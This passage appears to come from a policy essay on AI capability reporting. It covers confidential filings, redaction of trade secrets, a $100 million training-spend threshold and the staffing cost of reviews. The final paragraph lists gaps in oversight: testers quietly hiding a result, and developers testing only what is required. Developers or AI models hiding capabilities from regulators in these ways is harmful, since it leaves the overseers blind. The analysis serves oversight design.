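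Confidential filing also deals with one of Khan's objections to public reports. OpenAI's blueprint would let companies redact trade secrets and security details, categories she calls "broad enough to absorb almost anything". She suggests giving the regulator a confidential, unredacted version so it can check what the public one omits. A short capability notice would need no public version, although the agency could publish yearly totals.

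ARI would limit the burden by covering only companies that spend at least $100 million a year on training. At the working speeds assumed earlier, writing 30 new research assignments and reading 40 logs every month would occupy two or three full-time researchers. That is a small burden for those companies but a heavy one for a start-up. Testing for biological or cyber dangers would cost more, and the largest burden might be the wait for results before staff could use a new model.

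Some of the problem would remain. Narrow coverage would miss a small company that makes an unexpected breakthrough, and an American law may not reach a foreign developer. Twelve testers who agreed to keep quiet could probably hide a result for weeks. A developer could also run every required test honestly but put little effort into finding abilities that the tests don't measure. An examiner can penalise a company for a missing record, but would find it very hard to prove that the company should have thought to test for something else.
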